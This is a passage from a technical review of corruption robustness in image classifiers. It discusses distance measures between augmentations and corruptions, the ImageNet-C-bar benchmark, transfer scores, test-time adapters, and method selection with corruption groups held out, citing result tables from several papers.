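| Scheme | Sampled augmentations | Centre | MMD to fog | MSD to fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
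| Narrow | (2, 1), (4, 1), (3, 0), (3, 2) | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Broad | (3, 3), (−3, 2), (−3, −3), (3, −2) | (0, 0) | 5 | 1 |

The narrow scheme is closer to fog by MMD and the broad one by MSD. If fog were known to be the only corruption the model would face, it would make sense to match fog's whole distribution. A scheme meant for unknown corruptions has to cover a wide range, so its centre will be far from most of them even if some of its samples are close.

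### How rare can a useful example be?

Which of the two distances follows the error rate is a question for experiment. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. If a share $q$ of the augmentations is impulse noise, the centre of the mixture lies on the straight line between the centres of the two corruptions, so

$$d_{\mathrm{MMD}}=(1-q)\,\lVert\mu_{\text{blur}}-\mu_{\text{impulse}}\rVert .$$

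MMD therefore grows steadily as impulse noise becomes rarer in the mixture. The error, however, stayed low until almost no impulse noise was left. MSD also stayed low, because it is a minimum and a single case of impulse noise is enough to keep it low. Even a share of 0.1% leaves about 100 such cases in a sample of 100,000.

Mintun and colleagues attribute the low error to neural networks' ability to memorise rare examples. Since the test images were new, the networks must have learned something about the noise itself and not only about particular noisy pictures. Rare examples can still be numerous. Mintun and colleagues elsewhere count about 5 million augmented images in a normal training run, and 1% of a run that long is 50,000 noisy pictures. The experiment therefore shows that a small share of noisy pictures can be enough, but not that a handful can. Because impulse noise was in the training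 mixture, the experiment also doesn't test generalisation to unseen types of corruption.

In a second experiment, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 transforms from AugMix, which blends several chains of simple operations, and sorted them by distance to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They then trained networks on fixed subsets made up of the closest transforms, the farthest, or a random selection.

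Training on about 1,000 random transforms was enough to match ordinary AugMix, which uses millions of different ones. Training on roughly 100 of the transforms closest to the test corruptions beat ordinary AugMix by only about 1 percentage point, even though the network saw useful transforms all the time. Training on the farthest transforms did about 5 points worse. Having a similar transform in the training set at all therefore mattered more than how often it appeared, so a designer can probably add augmentations aimed at other corruptions without losing much performance on the original ones. Selecting transforms by distance in this way is not a usable training method, because it relies on the test corruptions.

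### The experiment with 512 schemes

For the main experiment, Mintun and colleagues built augmentation schemes from the nine basic transforms used in AugMix. Five are geometric (rotation, and shearing or shifting along either axis) and four alter colour or tone, such as *solarize*, which inverts part of the brightness range. Each transform can be included or left out, which gives $2^9=512$ schemes, counting the empty one. The program applied a scheme's transforms either one after another or to separate copies of the image, which it then blended.

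They trained a WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 with each scheme and measured its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, averaged over severities. For each corruption, they computed the Spearman rank correlation between MSD and error, which is 1 if schemes with larger distances always have larger errors and about 0 if the rankings by distance and by error are unrelated.

| Category | Rank correlation of MSD with error (in brackets: features from a VGG network) |
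|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 0.76 (0.70), shot 0.83 (0.78), impulse 0.90 (0.92) |
| Blur | defocus 0.83 (0.78), glass 0.69 (0.66), motion 0.86 (0.81), zoom 0.77 (0.68) |
| Weather | snow 0.65 (0.53), frost 0.66 (0.66), fog 0.68 (0.60), brightness 0.27 (0.08) |
| Digital | contrast 0.66 (0.65), elastic 0.77 (0.74), pixelate 0.35 (0.29), JPEG 0.33 (0.26) |

The correlation exceeds 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including some from each of the four categories. MMD, by contrast, typically correlates poorly with error.

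Two examples help explain the distances. Solarize and impulse noise both add bright pixels to a picture, though in different ways, and schemes with solarize were much closer to impulse noise than those without it. Likewise, schemes that included sideways shifts (*x-translation*) were much closer to motion blur. Neither transform had much effect on the distance to the other corruption.

Mintun and colleagues also compared three published methods with the 512 schemes. The first was AugMix without its usual extra loss term. *Patch Gaussian* adds Gaussian noise inside a square patch of the image. *AutoAugment* applies combinations of geometric and colour operations chosen by an automatic search for low error on clean images. The three methods broadly followed the same trend as the 512 schemes. As expected, Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions, but it was also close to glass blur,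 which resembles noise. This resemblance may be why Rusak and colleagues' noise training raised accuracy on glass blur by 11 points. AutoAugment was close to contrast and defocus blur because its operations include contrast changes and Gaussian blurring. Mintun and colleagues deliberately left such direct overlaps in for this analysis.

The correlations alone do not show that similarity causes the lower error. The schemes are overlapping subsets of the same nine transforms, and each transform is in half of them, so a single transform that lowers both distance and error can produce much of a correlation. Adding transforms also tends to spread out a scheme's cloud, which brings its nearest point closer to many corruptions at once, but the greater variety might lower error for some other reason. The correlations pool small and large schemes, so they do not separate these effects.

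The AugMix subsets are better evidence, because the close and far subsets had the same number of transforms from the same source. The far transforms may still differ from the close ones in strength as well as kind. Similarity probably accounts for a good part of the benefit, but the values of 0.8 or 0.9 don't measure the size of its causal effect.

In another test, Mintun and colleagues took a network trained with default augmentation and, without further training, recomputed its normalisation statistics on augmented images. Its errors on the corruptions still correlated with MSD, though less strongly than after full training. Part of the benefit of augmentation may therefore come from a fairly crude adjustment to the average size and spread of the activations.

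### Where the distance misleads

The measure fails most clearly on brightness, where the correlation is 0.27. Mintun and colleagues suspect that their features represent brightness badly because it is a single property that already varies a lot between images. Averaging over images could make this worse. If a transform moves one image's activations by (3, 0) and another's by (−3, 0), the average is (0, 0), the same as for no transform. The error rates on brightness were also all roughly between 5% and 7%, so small chance differences can reorder the schemes.

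Pixelation and JPEG compression are harder to explain. One of the nine basic transforms reduces the number of tones, which resembles JPEG compression, yet the correlation for JPEG is only 0.33. Either the features do not capture this resemblance or it does not help the classifier much.

The distance measure also failed in individual cases. AutoAugment's distance to fog did not predict its error on fog. *Blue noise sample*, a corruption in the later benchmark ImageNet-C-bar, is conceptually similar to impulse noise, but the measured distance between them was large, perhaps because blue noise sample adds dark pixels instead of bright ones.

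All these distances depend on a trained feature extractor. The pattern held when a VGG network replaced the WideResNet, which is reassuring, but the distances failed on the same corruptions again. Two networks trained on the same clean photographs may well have the same weaknesses. Random variation is a smaller concern, since resampling the images and the corruption draws changed a distance by about 5% on average.

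MSD also ignores how often the closest transform appears in training, so a scheme scores the same whether that transform appears in half of all training images or in one of 100,000. The AugMix subsets suggest that this often matters little, but at some point an example must be too rare to learn from. Since a larger sample can only lower the minimum, comparisons between schemes need samples of the same size.

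A correlation across training schemes indicates which of many schemes is likely to do better on a given corruption. Its most important limit is that it does not convert a distance into an error rate for a particular network, or show which of two corruptions will cause that network more errors.

*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) varied the level of corruption separately in training and testing. For a given test level, accuracy was highest when the training level roughly matched it. But for a given training level, accuracy was always highest on clean test images, even when the network had trained on heavily corrupted ones, so similarity to the training level didn't predict which test level would be easiest.

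Finally, computing MSD requires the test corruption, so an engineer can use it to check a scheme only against corruptions they have already listed.

### Measuring similarity by transfer itself

The overlapping score of Laugros and colleagues directly measures how much training on one corruption helps with another, so it needs no feature space. For ImageNet-C, they trained a ResNet-18 on each of the 15 corruptions, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet and corrupting half of every batch. They then tested each network on all the corruptions. A second set of networks, using DenseNet-121, gave very similar scores. Training all thirty networks took two weeks on one GPU.

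Such a score summarises transfer, so it cannot explain it. It becomes informative when it predicts the results of networks that were not used to compute it. Laugros and colleagues searched for corruptions that had zero overlap with any corruption in ImageNet-C and found two. *Border* paints the edge of the image a uniform shade, and *obstruction* covers a square area in the same way. If the scores are meaningful, methods that do well on ImageNet-C should not help with these two.

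They checked this on four published versions of ResNet-50. Three used methods already described: stylised images, AugMix, and adversarial noise training with clumped noise. The fourth used *DeepAugment*, which distorts training images by passing them through an image-processing network with altered weights. The table gives corruption errors relative to AlexNet's; lower is better. The first group contains the noise, blur and pixelation corruptions, which overlap most with the rest of the benchmark.

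| Network | Noises, blurs, pixelation | Other 7 types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylised images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Adversarial noise | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four networks improved on ImageNet-C, and more on the overlapping group than on the rest. Three of them did worse than the standard network on both new corruptions, border and obstruction. The fourth, AugMix, improved slightly on border and did not change on obstruction. The prediction was correct, but the evidence for it comes from two corruptions that cover up parts of the image in much the same way.

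In a follow-up paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) computed the overlap scores for 40 corruptions, giving each corruption a list of 40 scores. They then used a clustering program to group corruptions with similar lists into six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is mixed.

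The researchers then measured how much accuracy 21 published networks lost on each corruption. Across these networks, the losses on two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories. The networks covered several architectures and training methods, so the categories apply beyond the ResNet-18s used to build them. They are a better basis for deciding what to hold out of training than the four original headings of ImageNet-C. However, every new corruption requires training another network.

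### Other distances

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, kept the idea of the nearest sample but applied it to individual images. PRIME is an augmentation method that mixes random filters, smooth warps and colour changes. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers made 75 corrupted versions of each (15 types at five severities) and 100 augmented versions. They then looked for the augmented version closest to each corrupted one:

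$$\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\min_{t}\Big\{1-\cos\big(\phi(\hat x_n^{\,c}),\,\phi(\tilde x_n^{\,t})\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $N=1000$, $C=75$, $\hat x_n^{\,c}$ is a corrupted version of photograph $n$, $\tilde x_n^{\,t}$ is an augmented one, and $\phi$ gives the features from SimCLRv2, a separately trained network. The measure compares versions of the same photograph, so opposite changes in different photographs cannot cancel out as they can in MSD.

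| Augmentation | Average distance (×10⁻³) | Median distance (×10⁻³) | Corruption accuracy, ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 6.4 | 49.7 |
| AugMix | 17.5 | 2.6 | 60.7 |
| PRIME | 7.7 | 1.6 | 71.6 |

PRIME's average distance is less than half of AugMix's, but its median is lower by a smaller proportion. The biggest difference is therefore probably on corruptions that are far from AugMix's augmentations. Modas and colleagues suggest that PRIME's smaller distances may explain its higher accuracy. That fits the results for MSD, but three rows are too few to establish a relationship.

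PRIME adds no noise to the training images, but its colour changes alone raised accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27.3% to 67.4%. The recoloured images look noisy after mixing, so it would be wrong to count noise as completely unseen based on the names of the augmentations.

Distances between whole distributions are useful when the target is known. In *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020) measured the least total movement needed to turn one labelled dataset into another, and proposed using this distance to choose augmentations. In one test, they altered MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and transferred networks to USPS, a different set. Cropping the digits helped and rotating them hurt, which matched the distances.

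Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, developed a faster approximation that compares many one-dimensional projections of the data. They varied the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of Tiny-ImageNet, a small-image version of ImageNet, before transferring a ResNet-50 to CIFAR-10. Larger distances went with lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.74, against −0.70 for the exact distance. This does not contradict the failure of MMD, because the target was the whole of CIFAR-10 and there was no benefit in an augmentation covering anything else.

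*Affinity and Diversity* (2020) measures how far an augmentation moves images from the distribution a given model has learned. This is a distance from clean data and does not depend on the test corruption. A shift away from clean data is not necessarily harmful. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves corruption robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025), applying the style of paintings to computer-generated training images made them much less like the originals according to FID, a distance based on the average and spread of image features, yet CIFAR-100 classifiers became more accurate and more robust.

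Some recent measures compare models instead of shifts. The score in *STAMP* (2026) ranked 27 models on each ImageNet-C corruption, and its correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.76 for contrast to 0.93 for brightness, the corruption on which MSD did worst. The two measures have different uses, though, because STAMP helps to choose among finished models and does not predict whether training on noise will help in fog. *RADAR* (2026), which compares internal representations to estimate how well a model will transfer, did best at the heaviest severity of ImageNet-C and was competitive at the mildest, but an older statistical measure did better at the intermediate severity 3.

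### A forecast for one robot

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, also used the nearest-sample idea to make forecasts for individual models. They tried to predict how often a robot arm would fail to grasp an object after a change in its surroundings. The arm runs a *policy*, a network that turns camera images into movements. They trained two policies of different designs on more than 3,000 demonstrations, and each succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials. The forecast for a new condition, such as red lighting, has four steps.

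1. An image generator edits ordinary camera pictures to show the new condition, giving 100 edited pictures.
2. The policy turns each picture into a list of internal activations. The program measures the average distance from this list to those of the 5 or 10 most similar training pictures.
3. It flags a picture as anomalous if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of ordinary pictures flagged is about the same as the ordinary failure rate, here 35%.
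4. The predicted success rate is the share of edited pictures that it does not flag.

Unlike MSD, this method uses the features of the model being evaluated. It also uses a threshold to turn distances into a success rate, which a rank correlation cannot do.

Majumdar and colleagues tested both policies in twelve changed conditions, with at least 20 real trials for each. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.8 for one policy, with an average error of 10 percentage points, and 0.7 for the other, with an average error of 19 points. With 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 9 points. The predictions for the first policy were therefore about as accurate as this many trials could measure, but those for the second were off by more than chance can explain.

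Some of the correct forecasts were not obvious. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut the robot's success rate from about 65% to 10%, even though the demonstrations included objects in many positions. A person standing close to the table, a much more noticeable change, made little difference.

The researchers then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecast performance: blue light, a blue table and a changed table height. Further training on these demonstrations improved success by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five under other colours of light and table, for which the robot had no new demonstrations. A similarity measure would predict this kind of transfer, because red light, for example, is similar to blue light.

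The forecasts can only cover changes that show up in a picture. If someone replaced an object with a heavier one that looked the same, the forecast would not change, but the robot might drop the new object.

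## Testing on corruptions chosen to be dissimilar

If progress on ImageNet-C comes largely from augmentations that resemble its 15 corruptions, those augmentations should help less on dissimilar corruptions. To check this, Mintun and colleagues built the test sets ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar, its small-image counterpart.

### Choosing the ten corruptions

The procedure for ImageNet-C-bar had four steps.

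1. The researchers adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online. These included warps, blurs, colour distortions, noises and patterns that hide part of the picture. Each had ten severities, all mild enough for a person to recognise the image.
2. They drew 100,000 candidate benchmarks at random, each with ten corruption types at five severities. A candidate qualified only if a baseline network with default augmentation made about as many errors on it as on ImageNet-C, to within 1%.
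3. They measured each candidate's distance from ImageNet-C in feature space.
4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by their average contribution to that distance, repeated the whole process five times, and kept the top ten.

The distance in the third step is

$$d(\mathbb{C}_{\text{new}},\mathbb{C}_{\text{old}})=\mathbb{E}_{c\in\mathbb{C}_{\text{new}}}\Big[\min_{c'\in\mathbb{C}_{\text{old}}}d_{\mathrm{MMD}}(c,c')\Big],$$

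where $d_{\mathrm{MMD}}$ is the distance between the centres of two corruptions. Because of the minimum, a new corruption counts as distant only if it is far from every corruption in ImageNet-C.

Matching the difficulty matters because heavier distortions tend to lie farther away. Without that restriction, the search would probably have picked the most destructive corruptions at their highest severities, and every method would have looked worse simply because the images were more heavily distorted.

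Mintun and colleagues fixed their selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed, and the procedure used only a network trained with default augmentation. They therefore could not have favoured corruptions on which a particular method failed. But the procedure measures distance from ImageNet-C, not from the augmentations, so one of the ten new corruptions could still closely resemble an augmentation that a method uses.

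### How much of each gain survives

The baseline in the next table is a ResNet-50 with default augmentation. The last column divides a method's gain over that baseline on the new set by its gain on the old one:

$$\text{surviving share}=\frac{e^{\text{base}}_{\text{new}}-e^{\text{method}}_{\text{new}}}{e^{\text{base}}_{\text{old}}-e^{\text{method}}_{\text{old}}},$$

where $e$ is the average error rate. For AugMix this is (57.7 − 52.4)/(58.1 − 49.2) = 5.3/8.9, or 60%.

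| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain, old set | Gain, new set | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Adversarial noise (clumped) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
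| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Every method lost part of its gain, but some lost much more than others. AugMix and Patch Gaussian were practically tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix was more than 4 points better on the new set. Patch Gaussian, which adds only one kind of noise, kept the least of its gain. Mintun and colleagues suggest that broad schemes keep more because they are similar to more kinds of corruption, and so are more likely to be similar to a new one. Stylised images fit this explanation less well, since they kept only a third of their gain despite looking unlike any of the 15 corruptions.

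A method that keeps a larger share of its gain on dissimilar corruptions does not necessarily have lower error. AutoAugment kept 65% of a small gain, while the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix kept 55% of a large one and had the lowest error on both sets. The share kept indicates how much a benchmark score overstates a method's benefit on other corruptions.

The last three rows are less comparable with the rest. For the first five, the researchers trained the networks themselves with common settings and averaged five runs. For adversarial noise and the two DeepAugment networks, they used a single network each, with weights published by the methods' inventors, who had trained under different settings. Some of the apparent gain may come from those settings rather than the augmentation. If the settings helped equally on both sets, they would also raise the surviving share.

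The methods rank in the same order on CIFAR-10. AutoAugment reduced error by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 6.1 points on CIFAR-10-C-bar, keeping 80% of its improvement. AugMix kept 70% (11.1 of 15.9 points) and Patch Gaussian kept 33% (3.3 of 10.0 points). Patch Gaussian had lower error than AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C (17.0% against 19.4%) but higher error on CIFAR-10-C-bar (23.8% against 21.0%).

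DeepAugment's benefit also depends on the dataset. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares augmentation methods on several datasets and finds that DeepAugment does poorly on CIFAR but excels on ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet. A surviving share measured on one dataset may not carry over to another.

### Is the new set simply harder?

The baseline made about as many errors on one set as on the other because the sets were designed that way, but other networks might not. Mintun and colleagues therefore tested five published models that do not rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness.

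| Model | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, weakly supervised | 38.1 | 39.2 | +1.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 | −2.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Noisy Student | 52.1 | 52.2 | +0.1 |
| Small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 | −3.4 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 | −2.8 |

Three of the five did better on the new set and one barely changed. This is good evidence against the explanation that ImageNet-C-bar is harder for any robust model. It also shows that the two sets match only approximately in difficulty, since the new one is 2 or 3 points easier for several architectures.

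The two EfficientNet models in the table have the same architecture, so they can be compared to estimate the effect of Noisy Student, a training procedure that includes data augmentation and in which a network learns from labels assigned by another network. Noisy Student lowered the error by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar, a third as much. One pair of networks is weak evidence, but the result follows the pattern of the augmentation methods rather than that of the other models in the table.

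### Two corruptions carry much of the result

Results differ greatly between corruptions, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the baseline's error on each of the ten corruptions and how many points each of three methods reduced it by. Negative numbers mean the method increased the error.

| Corruption | Baseline error (%) | AutoAugment | Patch Gaussian | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
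| Blue noise sample | 68.6 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 25.4 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 3.4 | −2.4 | −0.5 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | −1.8 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Single frequency | 79.0 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Brown noise | 37.5 | 3.0 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.9 |
| Sparkles | 32.4 | −3.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
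| Caustic refraction | 42.8 | −1.0 | 0.7 | 3.6 |

All the augmentation methods helped a lot with blue noise sample. AutoAugment also did well on checkerboard, perhaps because its rotations and shifts leave parts of the image empty, much as a checkerboard hides parts of it. Mintun and colleagues calculated that without these two corruptions, the error would be 57.4% for the baseline, 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix. AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would lose almost all of their advantage over the baseline, but AugMix would still be about 3 points better.

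However, they picked those two corruptions after seeing the results, and a different choice gives a different impression. Dropping sparkles and concentric sine waves, on which AutoAugment does worst, would raise its gain from 2.0 to 3.1 points, the same as its gain on ImageNet-C. This suggests that ten corruptions are too few for a stable average, whether the results are favourable or unfavourable.

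A better reason to be suspicious of blue noise sample is that it resembles impulse noise, a similarity the distance measure missed. This one corruption accounts for all of Patch Gaussian's gain on CIFAR-10-C-bar. Patch Gaussian cut the error on it from 42.9% to 9.0%, but its average error on the other nine corruptions was 25.5%, against 25.4% for the baseline. On one of those nine, *transverse chromatic aberration*, which imitates the coloured fringes of a cheap lens, it raised the error from 42.9% to 59.5%. The surviving share of 33% therefore overstates how well Patch Gaussian generalises to dissimilar corruptions, because the surviving gain came from a noise corruption.

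### Relatives that the exclusion rules miss

The usual rule removes only training operations identical to a test corruption, so AugMix kept *posterize*, which reduces an image's tones in a way that looks like JPEG compression. The weak correlation between distance and error on JPEG suggests that AugMix may gain little from this similarity, but measuring the gain would require training a network without posterize.

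To disclose such overlaps, Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets whenever the test corruption had been used in training. The networks trained on Gaussian noise have bracketed scores, as does the one trained on adversarial noise with independent pixels. The network trained on clumped adversarial noise has none, because the researchers judged the clumps different enough from the benchmark's noises.

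Their own averages cast doubt on this judgement. That network's accuracy rose from about 27% to 64% on the three noise corruptions, but only from 42.3% to 47.0% on the other twelve. The noises therefore account for about two thirds of its improvement on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C-bar, where blue noise sample is the only corruption closely related to them, the improvement was 41% as large.

The four validation corruptions allow a second leak. Speckle noise is not among the 15 test types, so researchers may train a network on it and report the score without brackets. Rusak and colleagues found that such a network reached 46.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 45.2% for stylised images and 48.3% for AugMix. The scores for individual corruptions showed that most of the gain came from Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which resemble speckle noise. This resemblance also leaks information about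 the test set when researchers use the validation types as intended, to tune a method, because a setting that works on speckle noise will tend to work on the test noises.

Methods such as DeepAugment and adversarial noise use a network to produce distortions, so they have no list of named operations to compare with the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a perceptually similar augmentation with the same care as an identical one. In practice, this means measuring the similarity or testing on a second, dissimilar set of corruptions.

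Recent work partly follows this advice. Siedel and colleagues report results on both the original benchmarks and the C-bar sets for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their noise augmentation excludes the noise types in the test sets but includes others. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* reports results on the C-bar sets for CIFAR, but only on the original corruptions for ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet.

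### A test set of fifteen items

Mintun and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C is tiny for the question of unseen corruptions, even though it contains 3.75 million images (50,000 photographs, each in 75 corrupted versions). They treat corruption robustness as a second learning problem on top of classification, with augmentations as the training set and corruption types as the test set. Counted this way, AugMix has about ten training items and ImageNet-C has 15 test items.

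Mintun and colleagues call for separate validation and test corruptions that are dissimilar to each other. Machine-learning researchers normally split their data into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set for the final measurement, because a score is unreliable if the method was repeatedly tuned on the test items. Researchers in image recognition have sometimes neglected this split because their datasets are so large and varied, but 15 corruptions are too few to justify doing so. The validation and test corruptions can be applied to the same photographs, because only the corruptions need to be held out.

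AugMix's results on ImageNet-C-bar show how much the small number of corruption types matters. Its average gain is 5.3 points, and its average error varied by only about 0.2 points across repeated training runs. But its gains on the ten corruptions range from −1.3 to 25.4 points, with a standard deviation of 8.2. If the ten were a random sample of all possible corruptions, the standard error of the average gain would be $8.2/\sqrt{10}\approx 2.6$ points. Testing on more corruption types would reduce this standard error, but using more photographs would not.

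The ten corruptions are not a random sample, and it is unclear what they should be a sample of. A camera in daily use is far more likely to encounter noise or fog than concentric sine waves, so failure on ImageNet-C-bar may have little practical importance. This is a fair objection to using the new set to forecast accuracy in the field. It is weaker as a defence of the old scores, because an engineer who could list the corruptions in advance would train on them directly. The difficult case is an important corruption that nobody has anticipated. Mintun and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that copes with every common benchmark and then fails in glare.

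### Holding out one corruption type at a time

Two papers from 2026 show how researchers now handle unseen corruptions. The first is about *test-time adaptation*, which means adjusting a trained model with the unlabelled images it meets in use. If $\omega$ stands for the trained weights, $\alpha$ for the few quantities that may still change and $x_t$ for the test images, the method finds

$$\alpha^{*}=\arg\min_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{L}_t\big(f_{\omega,\alpha}(x_t)\big)$$

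and then classifies $x_t$ with $\alpha^{*}$. The loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ cannot use the correct labels, because nobody knows them. Many methods minimise the *entropy* of the predictions instead, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes and low when it is confident. The weakness is that a wrong answer can become more confident without becoming right.

Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, propose a method called Drift-TTA that does most of its learning beforehand. They follow an image through the layers of a vision transformer and record the average activations $h_1,\dots,h_L$ after each of its $L$ blocks. Corruption pushes this sequence away from that of the clean image, and heavier corruption pushes it further. Small trainable additions to the network, called adapters, learn to push it back while the original weights stay fixed.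 The main part of the training loss is

$$\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(c(x))-h_l^{0}(x)\big\rVert^{2},$$

where $h_l^{\theta}$ comes from the network with adapters, given the corrupted image $c(x)$, and $h_l^{0}$ from the original network, given the clean one. Other terms match the final outputs, keep the corrections small and discourage changes to clean images.

A second variant learns without clean pictures, from pairs of corrupted and more heavily corrupted ones. Either variant can run with its adapters fixed or "online", where entropy minimisation adjusts only the strength of each correction. With fixed adapters, nothing changes at test time despite the method's name, so this setup directly tests transfer from trained corruptions to a new one.

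For the main results, Sabour and colleagues held out each of the 15 corruption types in turn, trained a separate set of adapters on the other 14 at all severities, and tested it on the held-out type. They call each type a "family", but other types from the same category remain in training. For example, the adapters tested on Gaussian noise had trained on shot and impulse noise. At the highest severity of CIFAR-100-C, the online version with clean training pictures raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 78.2%, compared with 75.7% for the best competing method.

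The gains on ImageNet-C are smaller and differ by category. With clean training pictures, the method raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 points for the noises, 9.0 for the blurs and 6.5 for the digital corruptions, but lowered it by 0.2 for the weather types. Training on the three other weather types evidently helped little, which fits the earlier finding that these categories group dissimilar corruptions together. Most of the digital gain came from contrast, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 53.0%. Training for that test included fog, which also washes out a picture, but this can hardly explain the whole gain, because accuracy on fog fell by 2 points when contrast was in training. Average accuracy over all 15 types rose from 55.5% to 60.7%. Four rival methods did better, the best reaching 66.1%, but they adapt to the test images.

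Sabour and colleagues recognised that 15 separately trained sets of adapters do not make a single model that can handle any corruption. In an appendix, they therefore trained one set on all 15 corruption types and tested it on the four validation corruptions. The table gives accuracy at the highest severity before and after adding the fixed adapters trained with clean images.

| Benchmark (vision transformer) | Speckle noise (%) | Gaussian blur (%) | Spatter (%) | Saturate (%) |
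|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 54.8 → 88.4 | 77.5 → 94.1 | 94.7 → 95.3 | 94.0 → 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 38.8 → 80.7 | 70.6 → 84.4 | 85.3 → 86.4 | 80.7 → 81.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 64.3 → 71.1 | 44.9 → 54.9 | 69.1 → 69.9 | 73.4 → 73.8 |

More than 90% of the total gain on each benchmark comes from speckle noise and Gaussian blur. These two most obviously resemble the training corruptions, which included three other noises and four other blurs. The other two corruptions, spatter and saturate, had little room for improvement on CIFAR-10-C. They had some on ImageNet-C, where a competing method that adapts to the test images reached 73.9% on spatter and 77.9% on saturate. The adapters achieved less than a fifth of that method's improvement.

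When Sabour and colleagues put the same kind of adapter into CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, accuracy on ImageNet's spatter images rose from 38.3% to 45.7%, a larger gain than on Gaussian blur. Accuracy on saturate images still barely changed. The adapters can therefore help with a corruption that has no obvious counterpart in training, but the spatter gain is the exception among these results. The researchers conclude that their method transfers to families "never seen during training". That is accurate for individual corruption types, but only spatter and saturate test it on unfamiliar categories.

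Their appendix also has a good example of treating the corruption type as the unit of evidence. On ImageNet-C, corruptions that displace the activations further tend to cause more error, with a correlation of 0.53 after accounting for severity. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole corruption types rather than individual images or severities. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.19 to 0.77, even though each error rate was measured on 50,000 photographs.

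### Holding out whole groups when choosing a method

A corruption can also influence a result without ever appearing in training, because researchers use test scores to decide which method or setting to keep. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, measured how much this matters. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of five techniques, 32 in all, at several settings each:

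- *vicinal risk minimisation* adds Gaussian noise to the inputs;
- *Mixup* blends pairs of pictures and their labels;
- *Wasserstein DRO* trains on small changes to each image, chosen to raise the loss;
- *label smoothing* makes the training labels slightly less certain;
- *KL-tilt* gives more or less weight to examples with a high loss.

They divided the 19 corruption types, including the four validation types, into noise, blur, weather and digital groups. They held out each group in turn and picked the best network by its error on clean images, on the other three groups, or on the held-out group itself. The last method selects on the test group, so it serves only to show what a perfect choice would achieve. The table shows averages over three repetitions at the middle severity.

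| Held-out group | Chosen on clean images: error (%) | Chosen on the other groups (%) | Chosen on the group itself (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 44.7 | 21.5 | 14.0 | 75% |
| Blur | 23.2 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 97% |
| Weather | 14.2 | 11.9 | 10.8 | 69% |
| Digital | 14.0 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 53% |

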